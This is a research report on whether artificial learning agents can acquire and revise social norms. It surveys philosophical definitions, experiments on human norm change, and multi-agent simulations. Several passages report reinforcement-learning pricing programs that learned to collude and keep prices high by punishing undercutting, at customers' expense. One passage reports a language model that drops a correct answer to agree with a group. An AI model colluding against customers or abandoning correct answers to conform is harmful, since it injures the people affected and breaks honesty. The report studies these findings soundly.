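# Can artificial learners trained in fixed environments acquire and revise social norms?

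## What is a social norm, and how would one recognise it among artificial agents?

A social norm is a rule of conduct that a group maintains by reacting to those who follow or break it. People who push into a queue or take a phone call at a funeral get glares and remarks, and most learn not to do it again. Such reactions are called sanctions, and they make a behaviour more or less attractive to whoever did it. Sanctions are usually punishments or signs of disapproval, though praise counts too. Unlike laws, norms need not be written down or enforced by officials. They vary between groups and change over time.

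Well before language models arrived, computer scientists were building populations of software agents that share rules. The subject has become more urgent now that such agents set prices, trade securities and deal with one another on people's behalf. This report examines two abilities. Norm acquisition is coming to know, follow or enforce a norm in force in one's group. Norm revision is a lasting change in what behaviour a group requires or forbids, and in its members' matching beliefs and conduct.

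### How artificial agents learn

Many agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after it acts. Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent has observed to what it does.

The usual formal model of several agents sharing a world is a Markov game. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) describes a cycle in which, at each step, the world is in some state and each agent picks an available action. Those actions, together with chance, determine the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Each agent searches by trial and error for the policy that brings it the most reward over time. Classical game theorists instead start from experienced players and ask what patterns of behaviour they could settle into. They call such a pattern an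 equilibrium if no single agent can gain by departing from it while the others keep to it. Many games have several equilibria.

Norms enter this picture through the reward. A compact version comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, who built a simulated world in which a newcomer runs errands in a café or a shop whose regulars live by a hidden rule. Call the rule n\*. For each move an agent makes, let w be 1 if n\* permits the move and 0 if it does not. The public sanction is then ω = 1 − w, and the newcomer's reward is

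R = R_task − λω,

where R_task is what it earns from its errand and λ, a positive number, is the price of a sanction. A forbidden move remains physically possible. The newcomer can leave by the wrong door and still finish its errand; it just pays λ for doing so. Learning where the walls are therefore teaches it nothing about the norm.

A training environment is fixed when its rules, rewards and possible actions do not change, though the other agents in it may. Two programs that set prices against each other can face the same customers and costs throughout training, but each also faces a rival whose policy shifts as it learns. NormGym is fixed in a stricter sense. Its background agents follow scripts, n\* stays constant within an episode, and a formula determines the sanctions, so no agent could decide to stop enforcing the rule. How much a norm can change depends heavily on which of these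 two kinds of fixed environment the agents are in.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights, the internal numbers that determine its policy. Developers then usually freeze the weights before using the agent. A frozen policy can still react to what happens, but only in ways that training has set. Language models, which are large networks trained to predict text, can do this very flexibly through in-context learning, adapting to what is in their prompt or memory while their weights stay the same. In NormGym, a language model agent spends 200 steps among the regulars, writing down and updating a belief about the rule. Li and his colleagues then freeze the belief too and test the agent in new situations.

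Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that learning during use is what matters for norms, because norms change too fast and differ too much between groups for an agent to rely on knowledge from its training data.

### Three accounts of a norm

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of a social norm. The introduction to a journal issue on the subject, *Social norm change*, reports that there is still "substantial ambiguity" in how researchers infer norms. Three accounts are most relevant to artificial agents.

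In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people prefer and expect. Her definition covers rules for situations in which people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. Such a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it too (a normative expectation). Some people comply only if they also believe that the others may sanction them.

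Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when nobody obeys it, as long as people know the rule and would follow it if they trusted others to do so.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of such preferences. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does. Bicchieri's norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. Two players with this ranking are in a different game, in which each does best by matching the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

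A convention needs no such transformation. It is a shared way of coordinating, such as driving on the right, that each person prefers to follow as long as the others do, and following it requires no sacrifice. Conventions and norms can overlap in practice. Other drivers and the police punish people who drive on the wrong side, for example, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) classes driving on the right as both conventional and normative. It defines a behaviour as normative when an established pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative.

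Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, start with shared judgement. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they describe social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour, which label some acts as good and others as bad. Each member can expect the others to share these evaluations, whatever any of them privately thinks. The labels matter because they let people punish together.

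An earlier model by Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, makes the point with two buyers and one seller. The seller charges a price P in every period and can save a cost c by delivering badly. A cheated buyer has only one weapon, which is to stay away for the next period. Let δ be the weight that the seller puts on next period's profit. A boycott by the victim alone costs the seller δ(P − c), and a boycott by both buyers costs twice that. Cheating pays against one boycotter and does not pay against two whenever

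δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

If the price is 10, the cost is 5 and δ = 0.9, the seller gains 5 by cheating but loses 4.5 if one buyer boycotts, or 9 if two do.

So the buyers must act together, but each has a private view of what counts as a bad delivery. They can coordinate by consulting a public classification, provided that it covers enough of what each buyer minds to make an occasional boycott worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast call this legal order if an identifiable body deliberately chooses the classification. In a spontaneous social order, the classification grows out of people's dealings with one another. This suggests that a new norm can arise when a recognised body relabels an act, or when people's reactions gradually change until the old label no longer describes those reactions.

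The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews identify norms by behaviour, without assuming a particular psychology behind it. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (Westra and Andrews, 2022) defines a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". Savannah animals crowd around one watering hole in the dry season, but this is not a norm, because no animal would react if another drank elsewhere. A pattern is socially maintained when members respond to conformity or nonconformity in ways that give one another an incentive to conform. They need not have any rule in mind. Someone who keeps getting jostled for standing still on an escalator may start walking through reinforcement learning alone. *Rule-ish Patterns in the Psychology of Norms* (Westra and Andrews, 2023) treats the rule as the theorist's rough description of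 the pattern.

Bicchieri had already rejected purely behavioural definitions because they would not separate a standard of fairness from a common habit such as brushing one's teeth in the morning. They also work poorly for prohibitions, since a successful one leaves no behaviour to observe. She also cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could help and claim a favour in return. They were avoiding a norm of reciprocity that an observer would hardly ever have seen them follow.

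Social maintenance addresses the point about teeth. To identify prohibitions, Westra and Andrews propose looking for punishment when somebody breaks the rule, or comparing similar communities. If left-handed writing is common in one community and rare in another, the second may well forbid it. The Ik remain a difficult case for their account, since people who avoid a situation neither comply with the norm nor violate it.

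### Three tests for machines

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) adapts the behavioural account to artificial agents and makes it stricter. It proposes three tests that researchers can run on any multi-agent system.

One can test for regularity by picking a trait of the agents' behaviour and measuring whether its variation across the population shrinks. If it does not, there is no regularity to explain.

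Anagnou and Salge break social maintenance down into three parts: the agents can affect one another, each has something at stake, and each has the means to raise or lower what the others have at stake. An agent has a stake in something if threatening it makes the agent act differently, and this definition makes no claim about feelings. To test whether agents are maintaining a regularity, a researcher removes the means by which they affect one another's stakes. If the regularity disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it survives, whether it counts as a social norm depends on its history. It still counts if the same community once enforced it, as with an internalised human norm. Otherwise, it comes from the environment, or the agents brought it with them.

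Language models can bring a regularity with them from their training data. In an experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, a model reads a prompt in which several participants all give the same wrong answer, and it often abandons its own correct one. The participants are just lines of text, so they cannot react to anything. Real people sustained the habit of agreeing with the group, and the model learned it from their writing. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity.

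To test for multiple equilibria, researchers run the system many times from similar starting conditions. If different runs settle on different behaviour, the regularity has the arbitrariness typical of norms. Sharecropping in India is a human example. In a survey of more than 300 villages, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share crops but does not determine the shares. If every run settles on the same behaviour, Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding, meaning that the agents influence one another but the structure of their interaction forces the outcome.

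High-frequency trading is their example of a system that fails this last test. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied exchanges that process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When the price of one security moves, the price of a closely related one is briefly out of date, and the fastest firm takes the profit. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, but it soon became obsolete when microwave links cut the time to 8.5. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median duration of these profit opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but their profitability stayed constant.

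The race for speed in high-frequency trading has a regularity, since firms converge on the highest speed that technology allows. It is also socially maintained, because each firm's speed reduces the others' profits, and no firm would invest in speed without competitors. But only one outcome is stable, since a market of slow firms would last only until one of them bought a faster line, and the others have no way to punish it for doing so. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and processes them together. An earlier version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* explains that this ends the race by turning competition on speed into competition on price.

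Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had reinforcement learning programs repeatedly set prices against one another in a standard economic model of a market with few sellers. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state and corrects it after every reward. Although the programs could not communicate, they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to keep the price up by punishing undercutting. When one program undercut the others, a price war of limited length followed, and then prices gradually returned to the high level. Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of sellers, made costs or demand unequal, and added several kinds of uncertainty.

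Anagnou and Salge think the case meets all their criteria. Prices settle, a price war hurts the program that undercut the other, and across 1,000 runs with identical parameters the programs reached different prices depending on their past interactions. The fit with the maintenance criterion is an interpretation of published results, though a strong one. A strict test would remove each program's ability to respond to the other's price and check whether prices fall. The case also shows that a norm need not benefit anyone outside the group, since customers pay the higher prices.

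A rule that every community enforces because every community needs it would fail a test that requires multiple equilibria, however harshly members punished violations. Westra and Andrews would still count it as a normative regularity. The requirement is still useful for studying revision, because a group can only move to a new rule if some other rule could also hold. However, Anagnou and Salge do not count an alternative that would be stable once a population was in it if no run reaches it from similar starting conditions. This exclusion suits the study of revision badly, because a sudden shock might carry a group to such an alternative.

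### The objection from expectations and shared intentions

Many philosophers and psychologists would deny that the pricing programs have a norm. For Bicchieri, people follow a norm because of what they believe others do and think right. A Q-learning program estimates that low prices lead to low rewards, which is at best a crude version of an empirical expectation, a belief about what others do. It has nothing resembling a belief about what its rival thinks it ought to do. The psychologist Michael Tomasello also requires skills and motives for shared intentionality, the capacity to act and think as a "we".

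*The emergence of human prosociality* applies this sort of standard to other primates. Subordinate chimpanzees leave a dominant animal's food alone, but this rule is neither binding nor general. Individual learning and fear of retaliation are enough to explain it. Almost the same description could apply to the programs.

Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, put this difficulty to the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who holds that people learn their norm psychology from their culture. Female fruit flies that watch another female mate come to prefer similar males, and the preference spreads and becomes a local tradition. If conformity through social learning is enough for a norm, flies have norms, which Monsó and Moore find hard to believe. If a norm requires explicit talk of right and wrong, animals without language lack norms by definition, which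 teaches us nothing about the animals. Heyes answers in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that compliance and enforcement are each necessary and together sufficient for an implicit kind of norm. The enforcers need not think of their own behaviour as typical of the group, or intend to make newcomers conform. By that standard, the pricing programs plausibly have norms, but the flies do not because they do not enforce anything.

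Westra and Andrews accept that even Mormon crickets show a normative regularity, because they conform under social pressure. When short of protein and salt, the crickets march in swarms up to 10 kilometres long, each chasing the one in front and fleeing the one behind, because a cricket that lags gets eaten. A narrower definition could add behavioural conditions, such as persistence after enforcement stops or the existence of multiple equilibria. The second condition might exclude the crickets, since hunger drives every swarm to march.

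Anagnou and Salge reply that a researcher who defines norms by human psychology can find them in machines only where machine and human psychology overlap, and that this overlap may be small or nonexistent. They would first establish from behaviour that a group has a norm, and then investigate what produces it. They do not object to the idea that language models have human-like tendencies, only to making such tendencies part of the definition. Work on animals gives their position some support. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) argue that human norms probably rest on many mechanisms, a good number of them shared with other species, though they call the evidence for norms in animals only suggestive.

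The reply works for detecting norms but less well for studying how they change, because two groups can behave alike and still differ in how easily their norms would break down. Bicchieri describes communities in which most women privately dislike the veil, but each wears it because she thinks the others wear it out of conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Such a norm may look as stable as one that everybody endorses, until people find out what the others think. A study of revision therefore needs the behavioural tests to establish that a norm exists, and some measure of what the agents expect of one another to explain why it persists or breaks down.

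### Four things that people call norm change

Reports of "norm change" cover at least four different events.

- An agent corrects a false belief about a norm that has not changed. A newcomer in NormGym who first suspects the wrong door and later the right one has done this, while n\* stayed where it was. It is learning, and no norm has undergone revision.
- An agent adapts to a norm that others have changed. An employee comes back from a long leave, finds that colleagues now frown at phones on the meeting table, and puts hers away. This is revision by an individual.
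- A group moves from one convention to another, as when everyone in a trade starts to call a tool by a new name. This is revision by a group, even if the new name is no better than the old one. The names that language model agents settle on in matching games belong under this heading if they later change.
- A group changes what it requires because of a social event, that is, something that bears on the norm, such as a new risk, a ruling, an unpunished violation or the arrival of dissenters. After an outbreak of illness, an office that used to admire people who came in with a cough begins to reproach them. This too is revision by a group.

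The newcomer and the returning employee both stop doing something that drew disapproval, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart from the agent's conduct alone. The observer also needs the record of sanctions, because the café's regulars had punished the same act all along and the employee's colleagues had not.

Beliefs complicate the first case. Bicchieri cites a study of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A landlord who learns the truth corrects a mistaken belief about the others. If all the landlords learn it together, the group itself changes, because they no longer have the expectations that might have supported a norm against renting to such couples.

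Behaviour can also change when no norm is involved. If an exchange adopted batch auctions, trading firms would stop racing, but this would not revise a norm, because the race was never one. A temporary disturbance does not revise a norm either. When Calvano and colleagues' programs fight a price war and then return to the old price, they are enforcing their original norm, which remains unchanged.

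## How do people's norms change, and which events change them?

Footbinding was the norm in rural China for centuries. The Manchu government began trying to abolish it in 1665, but at the start of the twentieth century the vast majority of women in the northern rural counties still had bound feet. Women in northern and central China began to abandon the practice in the 1910s, and within about 30 years the norm had changed completely. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, treat this as a typical pattern, in which a norm lasts for a long time and then changes much more quickly. Conventions can also change this way, as when Spanish writers preferred "sólo" as the spelling of the adverb "only" for almost a century, then quickly went back to "solo" in the 2010s, perhaps because it is easier to type on a US keyboard.

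Such histories show how a change unfolded but contain little evidence of what people expected of one another at the time. Several recent studies surveyed people about these expectations before and after a change, and their results provide a human standard for judging artificial agents.

### Why norms outlast their reasons

When foot-binding was the custom, a family that left its daughter's feet unbound made her less desirable as a bride. The first families to abandon the custom were hurt the most, since most others still followed it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) recreated this problem in a laboratory game with 1,020 people in 54 small societies, most of which had 20 members.

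In each period the computer pairs the members of a society at random, and each chooses blue or green. At first everyone earns more from blue. If the two members of a pair choose different colours, each pays a penalty that grows with the number of people in the society who chose the other colour. Blue becomes the norm. Then, in every period, there is some chance that each person's preference changes, after which they earn more from green. Eventually everyone would be better off if the whole society moved to green.

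Let b be what a person with the new preference gains by choosing green, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of people who choose green. Suppose that the penalty is proportional to the share on the other side. Someone who chooses green then meets a blue chooser with probability 1 − q and pays p(1 − q), so the expected penalty is p(1 − q)². For someone who chooses blue it is pq². The difference is p(1 − 2q), and green becomes the better choice once b exceeds it, that is, once

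q > 1/2 − b/(2p).

This share, the tipping threshold, is 43% when p is 10 and b is 1.4. The first person to move gains 1.4 but can expect to lose 10, although everyone would gain 1.4 if all moved together.

Somebody may still go first in the hope of bringing the others along. In Andreoni and his colleagues' model, a person who believes that their own move will speed up the change by γ rounds moves once the share of green reaches 1/2 − (1 + γ)b/(2p). With the numbers above, only someone who expects to save the group more than six rounds will go first. If b rises to 4, the tipping threshold falls to 30%, and an expected saving of one and a half rounds is enough. The model assumes that these beliefs have a mean of one round and a standard deviation of one, so about three people in ten would start the change when b is 4, and practically nobody would with the earlier numbers. It therefore predicts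 that societies with a threshold below 35% will abandon blue, and that the chance of change drops quickly to zero above that.

The researchers tested thresholds of 23%, 30% and 43%, and the model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of societies. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) gives the count as 23 out of 24. Everyone knew how fast preferences were changing, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain why some groups stayed with blue. In another condition, participants chose the penalties themselves and set them too high, which kept the harmful norm in place. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more than others did.

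The game shows that a penalty for early movers is enough to preserve a norm that no longer benefits anyone. It is weaker evidence about the psychology of norms. In most conditions the computer imposed the penalty, and the researchers inferred from the payoffs that participants would initially think blue was the right choice. Choosing a colour is also close to a convention. Andrighetto and Vriens criticise research on tipping points in general on similar grounds, including experiments in which a committed minority of about a quarter overturned an agreed name. In their account, early movers act on their own beliefs about what is right, while the majority follows later because its expectations of others have changed. If so, a new norm can take hold among people whose private views have hardly changed.

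### When a collective risk rises or falls

In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) measured expectations directly, every day for four weeks. Their 286 participants, all living in Spain, played one round a day online in anonymous groups of six, which the researchers reshuffled daily. Each person received 100 points and decided how many to give up. If the group gave up 300 in total, everyone kept the rest. If it fell short, everyone lost the rest with a probability of either 90% or 60%. One set of participants faced the high risk for 14 rounds and then the low risk. The other set faced them in the opposite order.

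If all six players give 50 points, each is certain to keep 50. If nobody gives, each keeps 10 points on average at the high risk and 40 at the low risk of 60%. The fall in risk therefore weakened the reason for the norm but did not remove it, since cooperation still left each player 10 points better off on average, compared with 40 before.

Every day the participants stated how much one ought to contribute, how much they thought the others in their group would contribute, and how much they thought the others believed one ought to contribute. The last two answers are the empirical and normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition. The researchers paid participants for the accuracy of these two answers, which they checked against the group's actual contributions and stated beliefs. On eight of the days, participants also said how much they would give depending on whether most of their group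 gave at least 50 or less than 50, and whether most thought one should give at least 50 or less than 50. The answer that matched the real situation counted towards their pay.

People offered 34 points on average when both expectations were low, 44 when only the empirical expectation was high, 49 when only the normative one was high, and 52 when both were. The normative expectation, which concerned other people's opinions and had no effect on anyone's payoff, thus raised offers more than the empirical one, which concerned their conduct. However, about 37% of people did not adjust to either kind of expectation, and another 27% gave less when they expected others to give more. On the final day, participants could pay to punish others, and they punished those who had given less than 50 almost three times as heavily as those who had given exactly 50.

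The researchers measured the strength of the norm by multiplying three scores: how far group members' expectations agreed, how well those expectations predicted what the others did and believed, and how narrow a range of behaviour they covered. Random answers would score 0.42. The average was 0.80 under high risk and 0.72 under low risk, and 75% of the high-risk groups reached 300 points, compared with 48% of the low-risk groups.

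Contributions reached the level of the other high-risk groups within one round when the risk rose, but declined slowly when it fell. On the first day at low risk, people who had come from high risk gave 49.3 points, compared with 46.7 among those who had just spent 14 rounds at low risk. After that, their contributions fell by about a third of a point per day. Szekely and his colleagues attribute the slow decline to the strength of the earlier norm. In their account, group members had come to agree closely on what to expect of one another, and each had reason to keep contributing as before while those expectations lasted.

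Vriens, Szekely and colleagues did not find the same result when they repeated the experiment in June 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, with 293 new people from the same pool (*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, 2024). Contributions dropped to 45.2 as soon as the risk fell, below the 50.0 that people starting at low risk had reached. Only 31% of groups met the target in the low-risk phase that followed high risk, compared with 47% in 2018. Perhaps people had learned from the pandemic that the need to cooperate depends on the current danger, but Vriens and colleagues could not test this. The new participants were also younger, and 83% of them were students, compared with 50% in 2018. The original experiment also had a weakness, because the two orders of risk ran in different months of 2018.

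It is therefore unsettled whether a strong norm by itself slows changes in behavior after a danger recedes. A comparison with the blue and green game suggests one reason it might not. Anyone who left the norm early in that game was worse off, whereas in the collective-risk game nobody could punish anyone until the last day. Only expectations held the norm in place, and these can collapse overnight if everyone sees the same announcement.

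The content of the norm hardly changed in either year. In 2018, participants who went from high to low risk thought at first that others considered 53 points right, on average, and later 51. In 2020, the average went from 53 to 50. Risk mainly changed how firmly people held to giving about half, which is a weaker result than a change in what the group requires.

Comparing the two years also tests whether an outside danger strengthens cooperation in general. Vriens and colleagues predicted higher contributions and higher expectations in 2020 but found neither. Norm strength rose only from 0.75 to 0.77.

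### What the pandemic changed

Surveys outside the laboratory found a similarly narrow effect. In *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024) ran a survey in 43 countries between April and December 2019, before the pandemic, and repeated it between March and July 2020, with 30,431 respondents in total. They expected norms in general to strengthen, because an influential theory holds that societies under threat become "tight", with strong norms and little tolerance for deviance.

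Only hand washing clearly followed the prediction. Respondents saw a list of six situations, such as coming home or shaking someone's hand, and ticked those in which people should wash their hands. The average number ticked rose from 4.07 to 4.50, with increases in 41 of the 42 countries with usable data. The increase was larger in countries where people feared the disease more. The strictness of government policy did not predict the size of the increase, although the study could have missed a small effect.

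Most other norms stayed the same. Respondents judged stealing shared resources and listening to music on headphones at a funeral about as harshly as before. Metanorms, norms about how people should punish violations of other norms, were also stable on average. General tightness fell slightly and people reported punishing others a little less often, but the researchers considered these changes practically negligible.

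The survey provides broad but indirect evidence about hand washing. It recorded what respondents thought people should do, not what they believed others did or approved of. Most of the 2020 respondents had not taken part before, and because the disease reached every country, there was no unaffected group for comparison. The evidence that the change was selective is more convincing than the estimate of its exact size, because a general drift in answers would probably have changed the other norms too.

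*Risk, sanctions and norm change* (Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini, 2024) tracked a single norm in Rome as risk fell and then rose. The survey covered 1,977 residents in ten rounds from June 2021 to February 2022, with a new sample each time. Respondents saw a picture of a supermarket queue and moved a slider to set the gap between customers, from 40 to 160 centimetres. They did this four times: for the distance that others keep, the distance that others think one should keep, the distance at which others would ask someone to step back, and the distance at which others think one should ask. The official rule was at least one metre throughout, but the authorities could not enforce it in a queue.

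Between June and August, weekly deaths in the surrounding region fell from 74 to 7. The distance people expected others to keep fell from 103 centimetres to 95, and the distance at which they expected someone to object fell from 91 to about 80. The distance they believed others considered right changed less and stayed above one metre. So people still thought that others endorsed the rule, but expected them to break it and to tolerate others breaking it.

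Deaths were rising again by mid-October, but the expected distance kept shrinking until mid-November, when it reached 92 centimetres. It then grew slightly but never returned to a metre, even though weekly deaths climbed to 123 by February. At the same level of mortality, the expected distance was about 7 centimetres shorter in the second period than in the first. Expectations about sanctions also recovered in part, from 80 to 85 centimetres, before dropping back. People therefore loosened the norm more readily than they tightened it. Some of the difference could come from the season, since the first period fell in summer and the second in autumn and winter. The survey also did not measure how far apart people actually stood.

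The study also tested whether a strong norm encourages people to enforce it. Respondents imagined a customer standing too close and said whether they would intervene. They were 7 percentage points more likely to say they would if they knew that most Romans approved of intervening, but 18 points less likely if they knew that most kept at least a metre apart. Some who would otherwise have objected saw no need to, because one violation would be an exception. These are stated intentions about imaginary scenes, but they suggest that a successful norm could weaken because people are less likely to correct the few violators when most others comply.

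### Learning how to punish

In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn metanorms just by watching others. They recruited 314 people in Quebec, mostly well-educated women, and showed each one 17 descriptions of bad behaviour, such as swearing at a children's daycare. Participants rated how inappropriate each act was, then chose between doing nothing, gossiping about the person, avoiding the person in future, and making a derogatory remark.

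Next they saw 22 different violations. For each, they guessed how an earlier participant had reacted and then learned the true answer. The researchers had selected these answers so that the punishment in 15 of the 22 was gossip for one group, avoidance for another and confrontation for the third. Finally, everyone judged the original 17 scenes again.

People became more likely to choose the punishment they had watched. In the gossip group, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. Avoidance rose from 1.2% to 2.7% in its group, and confrontation from 1.0% to 1.6%. Gossip rose clearly more in its group than in both other groups, but avoidance and confrontation each rose significantly more than in only one other group. Participants had never seen anyone react to the scenes they were judging, so they must have carried over a general lesson about how people respond to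 bad behaviour.

Participants' ratings of the acts did not change overall. But in scenes where a participant went from doing nothing to punishing, the ratings became harsher by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The study cannot establish whether the harsher judgement led to the punishment or followed from it.

These shifts were small and occurred in a single online task, and no later test checked whether they lasted. Inaction remained by far the most common response. Every group also watched people who punished more than the participants did at first, so the experiment shows people learning to punish more. It didn't test whether they would learn equally well to punish less, as members of a group must do if the group is to stop punishing violations.

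### Court rulings and private opinion

A court ruling reaches a whole country at once, so surveys before and after it can show who changes their mind and about what. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed the same 1,063 Americans in five waves, from March 2015 until four weeks after the June ruling that gave same-sex couples the right to marry. The research group later explained in Behavioral Scientist (*The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*) that participants' own opinions did not shift over the five months, but their estimates of other Americans' support rose sharply straight after the ruling, among both liberals and conservatives.

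The article describes this jump as twice the gain in personal support over the previous 15 years. That comparison is hard to take literally, because US polls had recorded a gain of about 20 percentage points in that time. The direction and timing of the change are more certain than this estimate of its size.

Other evidence on private attitudes is mixed. Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment in which people read that the court was likely to rule for or against same-sex marriage. Those who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support, and in this experiment their personal attitudes also became more favourable. Researchers in Iowa interviewed 503 registered voters just before and after a state court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. According to Pacific Standard's *If It’s Good Enough for the Supreme Court…*, younger, educated and non-religious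 voters were among those more likely to move towards support, while committed social conservatives did not change their views. The interviews recorded expressed opinions, so some people may have changed only what they were willing to say. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that, over a longer period, anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation. Private attitudes may thus follow a legal change slowly, or move first among people already inclined to agree.

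Researchers could not tell from the marriage ruling whether people were learning from the court or from the celebrations that followed, because both supported same-sex marriage. The 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion made it possible to tell the two influences apart. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed a panel of Americans after a draft leaked in May and again three days after the official decision in June. They also surveyed new national samples each time.

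Between these surveys, the perceived share of Americans who favoured legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the panel and 2.0 in the fresh samples, so the perceived norm moved away from the ruling. Personal support for legal abortion did not change significantly in the panel, but it rose by 2.6 points in the fresh samples. Clark and colleagues argue that people took their cue from the public reaction. The news widely covered protests and polls showing majority support for abortion rights, and people posted millions of messages about such polls. This explanation fits the direction of the shift, but the researchers did not vary what anyone saw.

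Hadfield and Weingast's account suggested that a recognised body could start a new norm by relabelling an act. The response to the abortion ruling shows that people can learn of the new label and conclude from the outcry that the community rejects it. However, both US studies concern perceived support for a legal right, which is only one part of a social norm. They did not measure whether anyone began to treat neighbours differently.

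### What a comparison with artificial agents needs

A fair test of artificial agents should include events both relevant and irrelevant to the norm being studied. People exposed to a new disease changed their views on washing hands but not on most other rules. An agent that becomes stricter about everything after one new danger may only have become more cautious. Events can also give conflicting signals, as the abortion ruling did, so it matters whether agents respond to an announcement or to others' reactions to it.

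Speed is harder to compare, because people change at very different rates. They revised their estimates of public opinion on marriage almost at once, took weeks to respond to rising deaths in Rome, and took decades to abandon footbinding. Calendar time means little for programs that can play thousands of rounds in an hour, so it is better to count interactions or observed sanctions. The Spanish players had 14 rounds after the risk changed, and the participants in Quebec saw 22 reactions. Tests should also cover both loosening and tightening, since a norm that loosens quickly may be slow to tighten again.

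To interpret why an old behaviour persists, a researcher has to know what still supports it. Players who stayed with blue faced a penalty for leaving it, and an agent that keeps an outdated rule under the same pressure is behaving much as they did. If an agent keeps the rule after everyone else has dropped it and nobody would punish a change, its behaviour is different from theirs, and it has quite possibly failed to learn.

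Finally, because private attitudes can differ from perceived norms, researchers should separately measure what an agent does, what it expects others to do, what it expects them to approve of, and what it would favour on its own. Language models can answer questions about their expectations and preferences, though their answers may not match their conduct. For agents that cannot answer questions, such as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, a researcher can separately vary what they observe of others' behaviour and sanctions, and check which change affects what they do.

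## Can agents trained in games form norms by punishing one another?

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned to punish undercutting by pursuing profit. With only a few sellers in the market, a program that punished a rival kept much of the benefit. But in a larger group, such as a queue, someone who confronts a queue-jumper risks an argument while everybody shares the gain, so each person would rather leave the confrontation to somebody else. Researchers have been simulating this problem for 40 years to find out when agents will punish anyway and whether a shared rule results.

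### Early simulations

*An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) presents the best-known early model, the norms game, in which each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. An agent breaks the norm whenever its boldness exceeds its chance of being seen. Breaking the norm earns it 3 points and hurts all the others. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a violator it has seen, though punishing also lowers its own score. Successful agents leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Agents learn nothing during their lives, so the population changes only by selection and mutation.

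Axelrod holds that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished for acting differently, which is close to the definition used here. Mintz-Woo (2010) notes in lecture slides that this makes a norm a matter of degree, measured by agents' boldness (their willingness to violate the norm) and vengefulness (their willingness to punish violators). Matthews (2015) re-implemented the model in *Evolution of Norms* and reports that a population can end up with almost no boldness and some vengefulness, or with everyone violating the norm and nobody punishing. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who don't punish violators. Vengefulness then rises faster and more predictably.

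Running the model for longer, or changing some of its parameters slightly, can reverse these results. A replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod, but not his suggestion that metanorms work only if agents' readiness to punish violators is tied to their readiness to punish those who fail to punish.

Computer scientists then turned to agents that learn. In *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997), Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied agents that choose whichever action has brought them the highest cumulative reward. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), Sen and Airiau had agents learn a policy by repeatedly playing the same game with other members of their society. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau explain in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* that this differs from learning against a single fixed opponent.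 An agent that keeps meeting different partners has to learn what works with the population as a whole.

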